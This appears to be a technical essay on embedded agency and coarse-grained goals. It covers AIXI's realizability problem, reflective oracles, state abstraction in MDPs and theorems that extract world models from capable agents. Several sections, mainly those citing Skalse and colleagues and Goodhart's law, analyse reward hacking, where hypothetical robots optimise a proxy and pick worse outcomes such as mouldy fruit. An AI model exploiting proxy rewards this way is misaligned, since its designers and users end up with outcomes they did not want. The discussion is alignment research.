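Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, applies a diagonal argument to observation. When an observer reads off a result, "the result is 'yes'" becomes a property of the observer. Aerts shows that an observer that can also swap the roles of "yes" and "no" cannot perfectly observe some of its own properties, and concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

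These theorems rule out a device that can answer every question, but Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it. A question about an apricot usually poses no problem, because the apricot does not move in response to the robot's forecasts.

More importantly, they limit what an agent can reliably get right, whereas φ concerns which differences between outcomes the agent's descriptions can express. The forecasting machine can describe a red lamp. It can also want the lamp to be on at noon, and can easily achieve this by answering "no". The theorem is only an obstacle when the goal is accuracy itself. In an example from MIRI, someone wants to draw an accurate map of a road's final route, but the construction team will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map can achieve this goal, even though the goal is clear.

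### Worlds that contain AIXI

Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses an agent considers. It fails for AIXI in any world that contains AIXI, because such a world has to produce AIXI's incomputable actions, but AIXI's hypotheses are all computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as incomputable to a higher degree than any environment in its class.

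A computable approximation of AIXI has a similar problem. Suppose it considers every program up to some limit on running time and runs them all before it acts. It then takes longer to act than any of those programs takes to run, so a program that exactly simulates a world containing it would run too long to be one of them.

How much damage this does depends on what the agent wants. MIRI points out that AIXI's predictions have a guarantee that does not require realizability. Suppose a predictor loses one bit for each halving of the probability it gave to what then happened. If some hypothesis approximates the world well and starts with weight 2⁻²⁰, AIXI's total loss will never exceed that hypothesis's loss by more than 20 bits, however long the history. But without realizability, the weights of the hypotheses may oscillate forever, and the agent may badly estimate latent variables, the quantities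 it infers but does not observe. Bad estimates are a serious problem for an agent with a model-based utility function, because the thing it wants, such as an apricot, is among those latent variables.

An agent that wants only reward has an advantage because reward is part of what it predicts. But good predictions alone do not show that it acts well. According to MIRI, all existing proofs that AIXI acts optimally assume some form of realizability, and nobody knows how well AIXI performs without that assumption.

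### Attempts to put the agent into the world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, make the most radical change. They begin by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then alter both, while an outside computer still runs the code. In the full version, the environment runs it too. The agent is nothing more than some bits in the environment, and it gets only as much computing time as the environment provides. Its value is

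V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all πₜ.

Here π₁ is the agent's initial program, and πₜ is what that program has become at time t. The environment's laws are in ρ, which gives the probability of each πₜ given everything before it. The utility function u scores the sequence so far, and γₜ is the weight of time t in the total. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value within a given length limit.

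AIXI's formula has a maximum in every cycle, but this formula has only sums after the initial program, because the environment does all the computing from then on. Orseau and Ring conclude that only those who write the initial program make a genuine choice, and add that these programmers are also part of the environment.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the utility function u with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed local rules. The agent is a block of cells, and u is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and can destroy the heart, so the best initial program has to avoid them. But that program need not represent the utility function. It could dodge gliders by reflex, without any representation of hearts. They also suggest a utility function that counts the live cells in the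 entire environment, which the agent may be unable to count.

The utility function can therefore be arbitrarily fine-grained, even giving every history a different number, because the agent never has to describe a history. However, the goal belongs to an evaluator outside the world, who knows ρ and u and works out the value of every candidate program. MIRI objects to this, describing the evaluator as a kind of superintelligent designer and noting that embedded agents cannot step outside the universe in this way. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Both objections seem fair, and together they suggest that the model is better at defining a good embedded agent than at explaining how such an agent could have a goal.

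Reflective oracles keep the agent's beliefs and repair its class of hypotheses. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An ordinary oracle can't answer such questions about machines that consult it. Those require a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation. A reflective oracle can answer questions about machines that consult it. Each question is whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

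This freedom is enough to avoid paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then does the opposite, outputting 0 after "yes" and 1 after "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the machine would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered "no", the machine would always output 1, so that answer would be wrong too. But if it answers "yes" half the time, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed. This doesn't contradict Wolpert's theorem, because the oracle gets only the probability right and doesn't predict which number the machine will output.

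Researchers at MIRI used such an oracle to build a reflective version of AIXI. The agent and the environments it considers are all machines that can consult the oracle, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. One advantage is that a computer can approximate a suitable reflective oracle through a series of guesses that eventually settle, and they do not know of an equally good result for AIXI. However, the agent still has unlimited computing power and, as MIRI notes, is assumed to know every consequence of its beliefs. Its goal is also still a sum of rewards.

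Wyeth and Hutter study a simpler idea, "joint AIXI", which researchers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail. Its programs print the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as if one process generated the whole history. A program gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about the world.

No program in the class generates the actions of either AIXI or joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter therefore allow for the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They consider a very simple environment where the reward always equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge to this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards falls to zero. AIXI's predictor does not have this problem, because the rule is one of its hypotheses and keeps its weight whatever the actions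 are.

Wyeth and Hutter also have a positive result about the predictor behind joint AIXI, which leaves some probability for the history stopping. If its predictions are rescaled so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1, it learns any deterministic computable environment, whoever picks the actions, provided that the history goes on forever. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness but leave the question open. They also don't know whether the failure would ever occur in practice. The action sequences that cause it are incomputable, so an agent that kept taking action 1 would never produce one. The negative result therefore limits what the predictor can guarantee, but it does not show that the agent behaves badly. The agent's goal is again the sum of rewards.

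*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents, along with how they all learn. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, so it has to learn about itself the same way it learns about everything else. The hypotheses include all computable universes, and the simplest get the most weight. With the help of the oracle, the hypotheses also include the true universe, so the agent's predictions converge to the truth, and several such agents can predict one another consistently.

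This changes what the agents do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical copies of an agent choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so classical game theory recommends defection, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Meulemans and colleagues argue that their agent would cooperate, because it treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's. It reasons about itself differently than AIXI does, but its goal is still reward. An agent can thus have a hypothesis about the whole kitchen, itself included, while its goal depends only on the reward it receives there.

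### Logic, resources and formalism

AIXI is missing from its own class of hypotheses because it is incomputable and the class contains only computable environments. This limit is specific to that formalism, and reflective oracles remove it. The regress of models inside models also depends on a particular assumption, that a description must be a copy of what it describes.

An agent that is slow to work out consequences is limited by its resources. A robot that knows the physics of its kitchen can work out more about the plate with a faster processor, and it can keep a fuller record of its own state with a larger memory. Neither helps it answer Wolpert's questions, because the obstacle there is logical. No processor is fast enough for a program to finish simulating its own decision step by step before making that decision.

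By the counting argument, some outcomes must logically share a description in any finite world where something outside the agent can vary freely. How many share one depends on the agent's resources. In the world of five switches, an agent made of two switches has to describe the states in groups of eight, while an agent made of four can describe them in pairs.

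## What does a coarse-grained goal keep and what does it lose?

A goal defined on an agent's descriptions can reproduce a function U of outcomes only if U is constant on every cell:

U(w) = U(v) whenever φ(w) = φ(v).

If U meets this condition, the coarse-grained goal loses nothing, and the agent can compute an action's expected value from the probabilities of the cells alone. If one cell is worth 9 and another 6, an action with an even chance of reaching either has an expected value of 7.5, regardless of which outcomes inside the cells are likely.

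Most functions don't meet this condition. Suppose there are 8 outcomes and φ sorts them into 3 cells, two with three outcomes each and one with two. A yes-or-no goal gives each outcome 1 or 0, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such goals. Only 2³ = 8 of them are expressible, the same number as for the three-band thermostat. Another 56 differ from some expressible goal on a single outcome, and the remaining 192 differ from every expressible goal on at least two.

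Splitting one of the cells in two raises the number of expressible goals from 8 to 16. Jakovac and Telcs (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving*, call a partition into cells a "context" and a function that is constant on each cell a "feature". A feature of a coarse context is also a feature of every finer one, so splitting cells adds goals without removing any.

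But the position of the boundaries matters more than the number of cells. Jakovac and Telcs compare two contexts for sequences of symbols. The first records which symbol is in each position, and the second records only how often each symbol occurs. Both can express the goal of writing a word with no repeated letter, but only the first can express the goal of writing TEA, because the second puts TEA and EAT in the same cell, however many cells it has for longer words. They call a task ill-posed when the current context cannot express any solution to it.

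### When the probabilities inside a cell change

A designer whose intended function fails the condition has to settle for an approximation. Suppose a robot has one description for a fresh apricot on the plate and another for dried apricots on the plate, and has no terms for mould or dust. There are four outcomes:

- In w₁ the plate holds a sound fresh apricot, with an intended value of 10.
- In w₂ it holds a mouldy fresh apricot, with an intended value of 0.
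- In w₃ and w₄ it holds dried apricots, with an intended value of 6. These two outcomes differ only in the dust on the floor.

The cells are A = {w₁, w₂} and B = {w₃, w₄}. Both outcomes in B are worth 6, so B is worth 6. The outcomes in A are worth 10 and 0, so the designer has to choose a single number for A, and the natural choice is an average. Nine out of ten apricots in the household's fruit bowl are sound, so w₁ has probability 0.9 within A, and A is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Since 9 is more than 6, the robot brings a fresh apricot from the bowl, as the designer wants.

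Then somebody leaves a crate of old apricots by the door, and only three in ten are sound. Taking one from the crate also leads to A, so the coarse-grained goal still scores this action 9, although it is worth 3.

| Action | Cell | Chance that the fruit is sound | Intended value | Coarse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a fresh apricot from the bowl | A | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Take a fresh apricot from the crate | A | 0.3 | 3 | 9 |
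| Serve dried apricots | B | not relevant | 6 | 6 |

The robot is now indifferent between the bowl and the crate, and it prefers the crate to dried apricots that are worth twice as much. The error of 6 is the difference between the two values in the cell (10) multiplied by the shift in probability (0.9 − 0.3). If the values in a cell are equal, as in B, no shift can cause an error. Otherwise the cell's value is reliable only if the probabilities inside it are the same for every action the agent considers.

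Neither φ nor U supplies those probabilities. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) plan with merged states by giving every state a weight, and they require only that the weights in each cell form a probability distribution. In their experiments, all the states in a cell have equal weight. Equal weights would make A worth 5, so the robot would serve dried apricots even with a bowl of good fruit in front of it.

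Statisticians have the same problem when they estimate the effect of a total. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, discuss causes such as years of education or calories eaten, whose components may have different effects. Suppose an extra calorie from one food raises some outcome by 2 and an extra calorie from another has no effect. Eating one more calorie could then raise the outcome by anything from 0 to 2, depending on the mix of foods. Tsao and colleagues conclude that every causal claim about an aggregate assumes, at least implicitly, a distribution over the ways of bringing it about.

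Tsao and colleagues concentrate on a method that estimates the effect of a cause from an outside influence on it. One study, for example, used restaurant prices to estimate the effect of calories on body mass. In the linear case, they identify two conditions under which the estimate correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. One is that the outcome depends on the components only through their total, which corresponds to equal values inside a cell. The other is that the intervention changes the components in the same proportions as the outside influence did, which corresponds to steady probabilities. They think the first condition makes the aggregation almost trivial and the second is highly contrived. The robot's situation is somewhat better, since a fruit bowl may stay much the same for years, but its goal would not reflect the change when it came.

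### Loss by whose standard?

The robot that takes fruit from the crate loses 6 as measured by U, the function its designer had in mind, but nothing as measured by its own goal, under which the bowl and the crate both score 9. If no designer had intended U, and the robot's goal were just to have a fresh apricot on the plate, the coarse-grained goal would have nothing to fall short of. The same is true of AIXI, whose indifference between the apricot and the photograph is a defect only for somebody who wanted the apricot.

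*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The definition is symmetric, and nothing in the functions themselves determines which is the true one and which is the proxy, because that depends on whose wishes count.

People are harder to classify. Someone who asks for an apricot and gets a mouldy one will say this isn't what she wanted, which suggests that "apricot" summarised a finer preference. But she may not have had that preference before she thought about mould.

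Coarse descriptions can still leave an agent worse off by its own standard. They may express its goal exactly but omit facts it needs to achieve that goal.

### When merging states costs nothing

The usual setting for this question is a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(u | s, a) of moving to state u after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). The agent maximises its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is less than 1. Cells in an MDP are sets of momentary states, whereas cells in the apricot example are sets of whole outcomes.

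Merging states costs nothing if the states in each cell agree in their rewards and in how they lead to other cells. A partition with this property is called a bisimulation. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the standard definition. For any two states s and s′ in the same cell and every action a:

- **Rewards:** r(s, a) = r(s′, a).
- **Transitions:** for every cell C, the sum of P(u | s, a) over all states u in C equals the sum of P(u | s′, a) over the same states.

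The transition condition applies to cells, so s and s′ may lead to different states as long as those states are in the same cell. The agent can then plan with cells as if they were states, and its best plan is also best in the full MDP.

It is not enough for states that share a description to have the same rewards, because their transitions may differ. Suppose a robot in a hall can push the kitchen door or walk to the pantry. Actions in the hall earn 0. Any action in the kitchen earns 10 and any action in the pantry earns 4, after which the run ends. The kitchen door may be locked or unlocked, but the robot describes both states as "in the hall". The two states have the same rewards but different transitions, since pushing the door always leads to the kitchen if it is unlocked and never does if it is locked.

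Now let the robot plan with the merged state, giving each hall state a weight of 1/2 and using γ = 0.9. Its model says that a push leads to the kitchen half the time and back to "in the hall" otherwise. The value V of pushing until the door opens satisfies

V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × V),

so V is about 8.2. Walking to the pantry is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot pushes. If the door is locked, the robot is still "in the hall", and its model again promises an even chance. It goes on pushing forever and earns 0 when it could have had 3.6. Its rewards depend only on the descriptions it has, so the fault lies entirely in how it predicts the effects of its actions.

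*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes a procedure for finding the right cells, which it credits to Givan, Dean and Greig. The procedure starts with all states in one cell. It splits cells whose members differ in their rewards, then those whose members differ in their chances of reaching some other cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the robot's house, it first separates the kitchen and the pantry from everything else, because of their rewards, and then separates the two hall states, because only one of them leads to the kitchen. If the house also had a radio that affected neither rewards nor movements, the procedure would never separate the states with the radio on from those with it off.

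Grouping equivalent states can greatly reduce their number. Abel and colleagues describe a grid called Upworld, in which an agent starts in the bottom left corner, can move left, right or up, and gets a reward only for moving into the top row. All the squares in a row are equivalent, so a grid of 10 rows and 4 columns reduces from 40 states to 10. A grid of 10 rows and a million columns would also reduce to 10 states, and the agent would do just as well as it would using the full grid.

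Some states match only after relabelling their actions. In Rosas's example, a walker steps forward by moving its right leg when the left is planted, and its left leg when the right is planted. Bisimulation as defined above keeps the two stances separate because it compares each action only with the same action in the other state. An MDP homomorphism can merge them. It maps states to abstract states and, separately in each state, actions to abstract actions such as "advance the free leg". Any two state-action pairs that map to the same abstract state and action must have the same reward and the same probability of reaching each cell. However, *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) cites a theorem that bisimulations and homomorphisms have the same expressive power. This is consistent with the walker example if the theorem's definition of bisimulation also allows actions with different labels to match.

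### The price of merging similar states

When states are merged only if they agree exactly, slight differences in the rewards or probabilities can lead to a vastly different partition, according to *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Abel and colleagues randomly generated an MDP with 100 states and could not merge any two of them without loss.

They therefore asked what happens when an agent merges states that are merely similar. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, and let all single rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that for any two states in the same cell and every action, the values of Q differ by at most ε. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent that follows the best plan for the merged states then loses at most

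2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best plan for the full MDP, whatever state it starts in. This holds for every choice of weights inside the cells, because any average of nearly equal numbers is close to each of them. The agent doesn't need steady probabilities when the values in each cell are close.

The guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. With γ = 0.95, as in their experiments, the bound is 800ε. No plan can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. It is also uninformative for the robot in the hall. With γ = 0.9 and all rewards divided by 10, pushing an unlocked door has a value of 0.9, and pushing a locked one has a value of 0.324, since the robot can still walk to the pantry afterwards. Merging the two states requires ε to be at least 0.576, which gives a bound of about 115, although no plan in such an MDP can earn more than 10.

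In practice, merging often loses much less value than the bound allows. Abel and colleagues merged states in a ten-state chain without any loss. In a task where a taxi has to deliver passengers, the agent did well until ε reached about 0.02, and then its performance fell sharply. They attribute the fall to the task being all-or-nothing, since a taxi that can't tell apart the states that matter for a delivery gets no reward. In the random MDP, where many plans are nearly optimal, the loss grew gradually.

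The agent needs to know Q to decide which states to merge. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that exact merging often requires solving for optimal behaviour first, which defeats the purpose. Abel and colleagues also solved each problem before simplifying it. Their second bound covers states with similar rewards and transitions, which an agent could estimate without fully solving the problem, but with 100 states and γ = 0.95 it is about 1,900 times as large as the first bound for the same ε.

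### Are human goals coarse to begin with?

If the intended function is constant over large sets of outcomes, an ontology with few cells may express it perfectly. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that human goals are like this. For example, a hungry person needs to eat, but it largely doesn't matter what, how or where. One way is to cook, which requires ingredients, but the cook can get them in any order. Goals therefore consist of smaller goals that are also coarse. As evidence, they cite a study that represented goals as short programs over abstract states and found that this captured much of how people infer one another's goals from their actions.

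Lange and Kording also think people plan at the level of their goals. Somebody deciding where to have lunch thinks about restaurants and routes, not the muscle movements of every step. Limited attention and working memory partly explain this, but Lange and Kording treat the coarseness of goals as a separate fact about people.

This seems right about the dust on the floor, but the qualifier "to a large extent" is needed because a hungry person does care whether her lunch is poisoned. She normally doesn't need to think about it because hardly any of the lunches within her reach are poisoned, so the probabilities inside the cell "I have eaten" are very steady. Lange and Kording also describe human goals as more flexible than a fixed function on cells. In their example, a cyclist on the way to meet a friend thinks of the bicycle simply as a means of transport until it gets a flat tyre. Its mechanical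 details then become relevant, and her immediate goal changes. A person who hears about a case of food poisoning at the restaurant can split a cell in the same way. The robot with the crate cannot do this, because its designer fixed both the cells and their values.

So even if human goals are coarse, a coarse-grained goal in a machine could still be harmful. The machine's cells must not cross the boundaries that people care about, including those people rarely have reason to mention.

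### What optimisation does to a cell

The main objection to coarse-grained goals is that an agent which optimises hard will find outcomes that the goal puts in the same cell but should have kept apart. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the general problem as Goodhart's law. A designer may choose an objective that seems highly correlated with success at the task, but the correlation breaks down when an agent optimises the objective strongly.

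Skalse and colleagues have an example that shows when this can happen. A robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, which are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to its owner. The owner simplifies and gives it a reward of 1 for each room. The robot's goal then depends only on how many rooms it cleans, so all the ways of cleaning one room form a cell, as do all the ways of cleaning two. The simplification is safe, but it stops being safe if the kitchen is worth 3. The values inside the cells show why:

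| Rooms cleaned | Robot's reward | True values if the kitchen is worth 2 | True values if the kitchen is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1, 1.5 or 2 | 1, 1.5 or 3 |
| Two | 2 | 2.5, 3 or 3.5 | 2.5, 4 or 4.5 |
| Three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

When the kitchen is worth 2, even the worst way of cleaning two rooms is better than the best way of cleaning one. When it is worth 3, cleaning the kitchen alone (3) is better than cleaning the attic and the bedroom (2.5), but the robot still ranks cleaning the two rooms higher. The apricot example has the same problem, since the values in A range from 0 to 10 and B's value of 6 falls within that range.

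Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in ten. Its expected reward is 1.1, which is more than the 1 it gets for cleaning only the kitchen. But the random policy is worth only 1.15 to the owner, while the clean kitchen is worth 2. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, including random ones, two reward functions always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that do well by the proxy does not help. But if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, a safe and nontrivial proxy always exists.

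These results show that a reversal exists somewhere among the policies, but not that an agent will find it, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. A coarse-grained goal also gives the robot no motive to look for mouldy fruit, because it is indifferent between everything in A. The danger comes from whatever else the robot cares about. Suppose the effort of walking to the bowl subtracts 0.2 from its score, and walking to the crate subtracts 0.1. The robot then scores the bowl at 8.8 and the crate at 8.9, so it takes fruit from the crate, losing 6 in intended value to reduce the effort penalty by 0.1.

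Easy ways of reaching a cell often lead to worse outcomes than harder ones, since quality tends to take effort. A better optimiser searches more thoroughly for easy ways, so in these cases it picks the bad outcomes in a cell more reliably than a poor optimiser does. If the easy ways were no worse on average, the more thorough search would do no harm. Experiments suggest that the problem is common but not universal. Skalse and colleagues mention a study that constructed proxy rewards by hand for a range of environments and found that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. They also describe several experiments in which the true reward first rises along with the proxy and then suddenly collapses.

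Rosas has a result that fits this pattern. He considers an agent that is still learning to solve a simplified version of its problem, and proves that the error in its estimates of value is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures the differences between states that the simplification treats as the same. Early in training, the learning error is larger, and a finer description would help little. As the agent improves, the abstraction error becomes the larger of the two. Rosas therefore proposes starting with a coarse description and refining it as soon as the learning error falls below the abstraction error. In tests on small problems, his method came close to optimal performance while discarding much of the information about states and actions.

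The rule works because the agent can compare the states within a cell by their rewards and transitions in the full problem. If the designer never thought of mould, the robot's rewards don't distinguish a sound apricot from a mouldy one, so the robot would calculate an abstraction error of zero for that distinction and have no reason to refine its description.

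## Under what idealisations does the mapping become one-to-one?

In g(φ(w)), the map φ from outcomes to descriptions can become one-to-one even if utility does not, because an ideal agent may be indifferent between outcomes it can tell apart. A chess player who could see every line of play to its end might still value all wins equally.

### The proposition

Every function U of outcomes has the form g(φ(w)) exactly when φ is one-to-one.

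Suppose first that φ is one-to-one, so each description fits at most one outcome. Let g(d) be U(w) if d = φ(w), and any number if d fits no outcome. Then g(φ(w)) = U(w) for every w.

Suppose that two different outcomes, w and v, share a description. Let U be 1 at w and 0 at every other outcome. U is not constant on the cell that contains w and v, so no g yields it.

For example, a world of three lamps, each on or off at two moments, has 2⁶ = 64 outcomes. An agent outside this world describes an outcome by listing which lamps are on at each moment, so no two outcomes share a description. The agent can therefore express all 2⁶⁴ yes-or-no goals, about 18 billion billion.

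If an agent can express six of those goals, φ must be one-to-one. Each of the six concerns one lamp at one moment, such as "the first lamp is on at the second moment". Any two outcomes differ in some lamp at some moment, so at least one of the six goals gives them different values. If φ merged the two outcomes, the agent could not express that goal. An agent that can express these six can therefore express every other goal too.

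### Five idealisations

The lamp agent's φ is one-to-one because of five idealisations, each of which can fail.

For the mapping to be one-to-one, the true world has to be among the agent's hypotheses. If there is a fourth lamp that none of the hypotheses contains, the world has 2⁸ = 256 outcomes, and each description fits four of them. If the hypotheses instead never allow more than one of the three lamps to be on, the agent has specific descriptions for only 16 of the 64 outcomes, and the other 48 share the description "none of the above".

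The agent must also be able to identify the world's states, not only its own percepts. Failing to see a lamp on one occasion is ordinary ignorance and does not affect φ. A problem arises when no possible observation could show which lamp is which. Suppose the lamps behave alike and the agent sees only how many are on. Swapping the names of two lamps throughout its model then changes none of the predicted percepts, just as with the programs that stored the apricot bit in opposite ways. φ is one-to-one under either naming, but the agent cannot determine from evidence which outcomes fit "the first lamp is on". If it limits itself to distinctions it can draw from evidence, it has only 4 × 4 = 16 descriptions for the 64 outcomes.

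The agent needs unlimited memory and computation, or at least enough for the world in question. With five bits of memory, it has at most 32 descriptions, so some outcomes must share one. Too little computing power leaves φ one-to-one but makes the goal harder to apply.

The ontology has to be final. Suppose the agent switches to describing outcomes by which lamps are on at the first moment and which lamps then change. The new ontology is as detailed as the old one, and its map is also one-to-one, but g is not defined on the new descriptions. To keep its goal, the agent needs the one translation that pairs each old description with the new description of the same outcome.

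Finally, the agent has to be outside the outcomes it ranks. If one of the three lamps is the agent's entire memory, the agent has two states and the world has eight, so the counting argument applies.

| Idealisation | AIXI | Planner in a fully observed finite MDP | Embedded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True world among the hypotheses | Yes, if the world is computable | Yes, its model is the MDP | Not in general |
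| States identifiable | No, only percepts | Yes | Not all of them |
| Enough memory and computing power | Yes, unlimited | Yes, by assumption | No |
| Final ontology | Yes, its percepts and programs are fixed | Yes, the states are fixed | No |
| Agent outside the outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the planner satisfies all five, and it does so because someone has chosen to treat the MDP as the whole world. A chess program's states leave out what the pieces are made of and the opponent's mood, so its φ is one-to-one on sequences of chess positions but very coarse on outcomes in the full sense. The planner also has to store the whole sequence of states, because if it stores only the current position, it gives every game that leads there the same description.

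### Standing outside is not enough

AIXI stands outside its world and has unlimited computing power, but its goal still gives the same value to any two outcomes with the same rewards. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes two kinds of agent that illustrate the role of the domain. Both receive noisy, incomplete observations of a hidden state and have a model of how that state changes. One is the utility maximiser of economics, whose utility function takes whole trajectories as input, including hidden states. The other, from theoretical neuroscience, has a "goal distribution" that gives higher probability to observations the agent would prefer to receive. This agent maximises the expected sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, plus a separate bonus for gaining information.

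Suppose an agent scores each thermometer reading by the log of the probability it assigns to that reading, with probability 0.9 for "warm" and 0.1 for "cold". A warm reading then adds about −0.11 to its total and a cold one about −2.30. A day on which the agent's body is warm scores the same as a day on which it is freezing and the thermometer is stuck on "warm". A utility maximiser can give those two days different values. The two agents are equally dualistic and can have the same model, so their goals differ only because they are defined on different domains.

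The five idealisations therefore make a one-to-one φ possible, but somebody still has to define the goal on the full descriptions.

### What competence forces

One might try to deduce from what an agent can do that its picture of the world is exact, instead of assuming it. The best-known attempt is the good regulator theorem, which the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

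*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem proves less than the slogan suggests. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, how unpredictable the environment is) must have a deterministic policy. The theorem then treats this policy as the model: the action it assigns to each state represents that state. But the policy may be constant. For example, a machine that has to keep the light in a darkroom steady can close the shutter in all weathers, so its "model" of the weather maps sun, cloud and rain to the same action. In algebraic terms, such a model is at best a homomorphism, which may merge states, whereas a one-to-one model would have to be an isomorphism.

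Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that are good at many goals. They assume the environment is an MDP without rewards, with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent observes the state fully and acts deterministically. It can take on any goal that consists of a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the hall and then the kitchen, or of a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

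The proof turns such goals into bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes, and a robot must press a red or green button and then push the door ten times. The robot succeeds if it presses red and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses green and the door opens more than k times. The chance of at most two openings is 0.38, so for k = 2 a perfect agent presses green. The chance of at most three is 0.65, so for k = 3 it presses red. An observer who varies k and sees the agent switch to red at k = 3 can estimate the door's chance of opening as 3/10 without watching the door.

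If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. For an agent with only 1% of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.99), the bound is 0.07 at depth 10,001. At depth 1, the bound is useless. Richens and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action, since even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

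The bound is also weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 101 may be off by up to 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so it may not have learned that the event can happen. A goal may be about a rare event, such as an apricot that looks sound turning out to be poisonous.

The experiment tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. Even so, the extracted model's average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth at which the agent did well on average.

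This is good evidence that broad competence requires accurate predictions, but we cannot conclude from the theorem that φ is one-to-one. Richens and colleagues supply the set of states, let the agent observe them fully, and define the goals in terms of them. If those states leave out the dust, the extracted model leaves it out too, however accurate its probabilities. They also make clear that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not how the agent uses it. The robot's button presses may reveal how often the door opens even if the robot has no description of doors for its goal to refer to.

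### Weaker assumptions

Several papers from 2026 drop some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to act at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. The proof needs this limit because an agent that chooses between the buttons by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that, for agents that act deterministically, goals with just two alternatives are enough, such as "r successes in a row or s failures in a row". The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

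*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows random policies and requires the agent to do well only on average. For one choice of a free parameter, the average error is at most about 1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of attempts at the transition and δ̄ is the agent's average shortfall. Unlike in the original bound, the shortfall term does not shrink as n grows, so with an average shortfall of 0.02 the bound never falls below 0.03.

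Partial observability is more important for embedded agents, and the results depend on how one states the goals. Cifuentes proves that his theorem for random policies still holds when the agent cannot see the state, even if all states look the same to it. He calls this counterintuitive, but it holds because his goals still refer to the hidden states. After pressing a button, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually come across the door often enough. It only has to know which bet is better, and it may win without ever finding out. If all states look the same, the agent could not have learned which bet is better from its own observations, so it would have to get that knowledge elsewhere, such as from its designer. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick.

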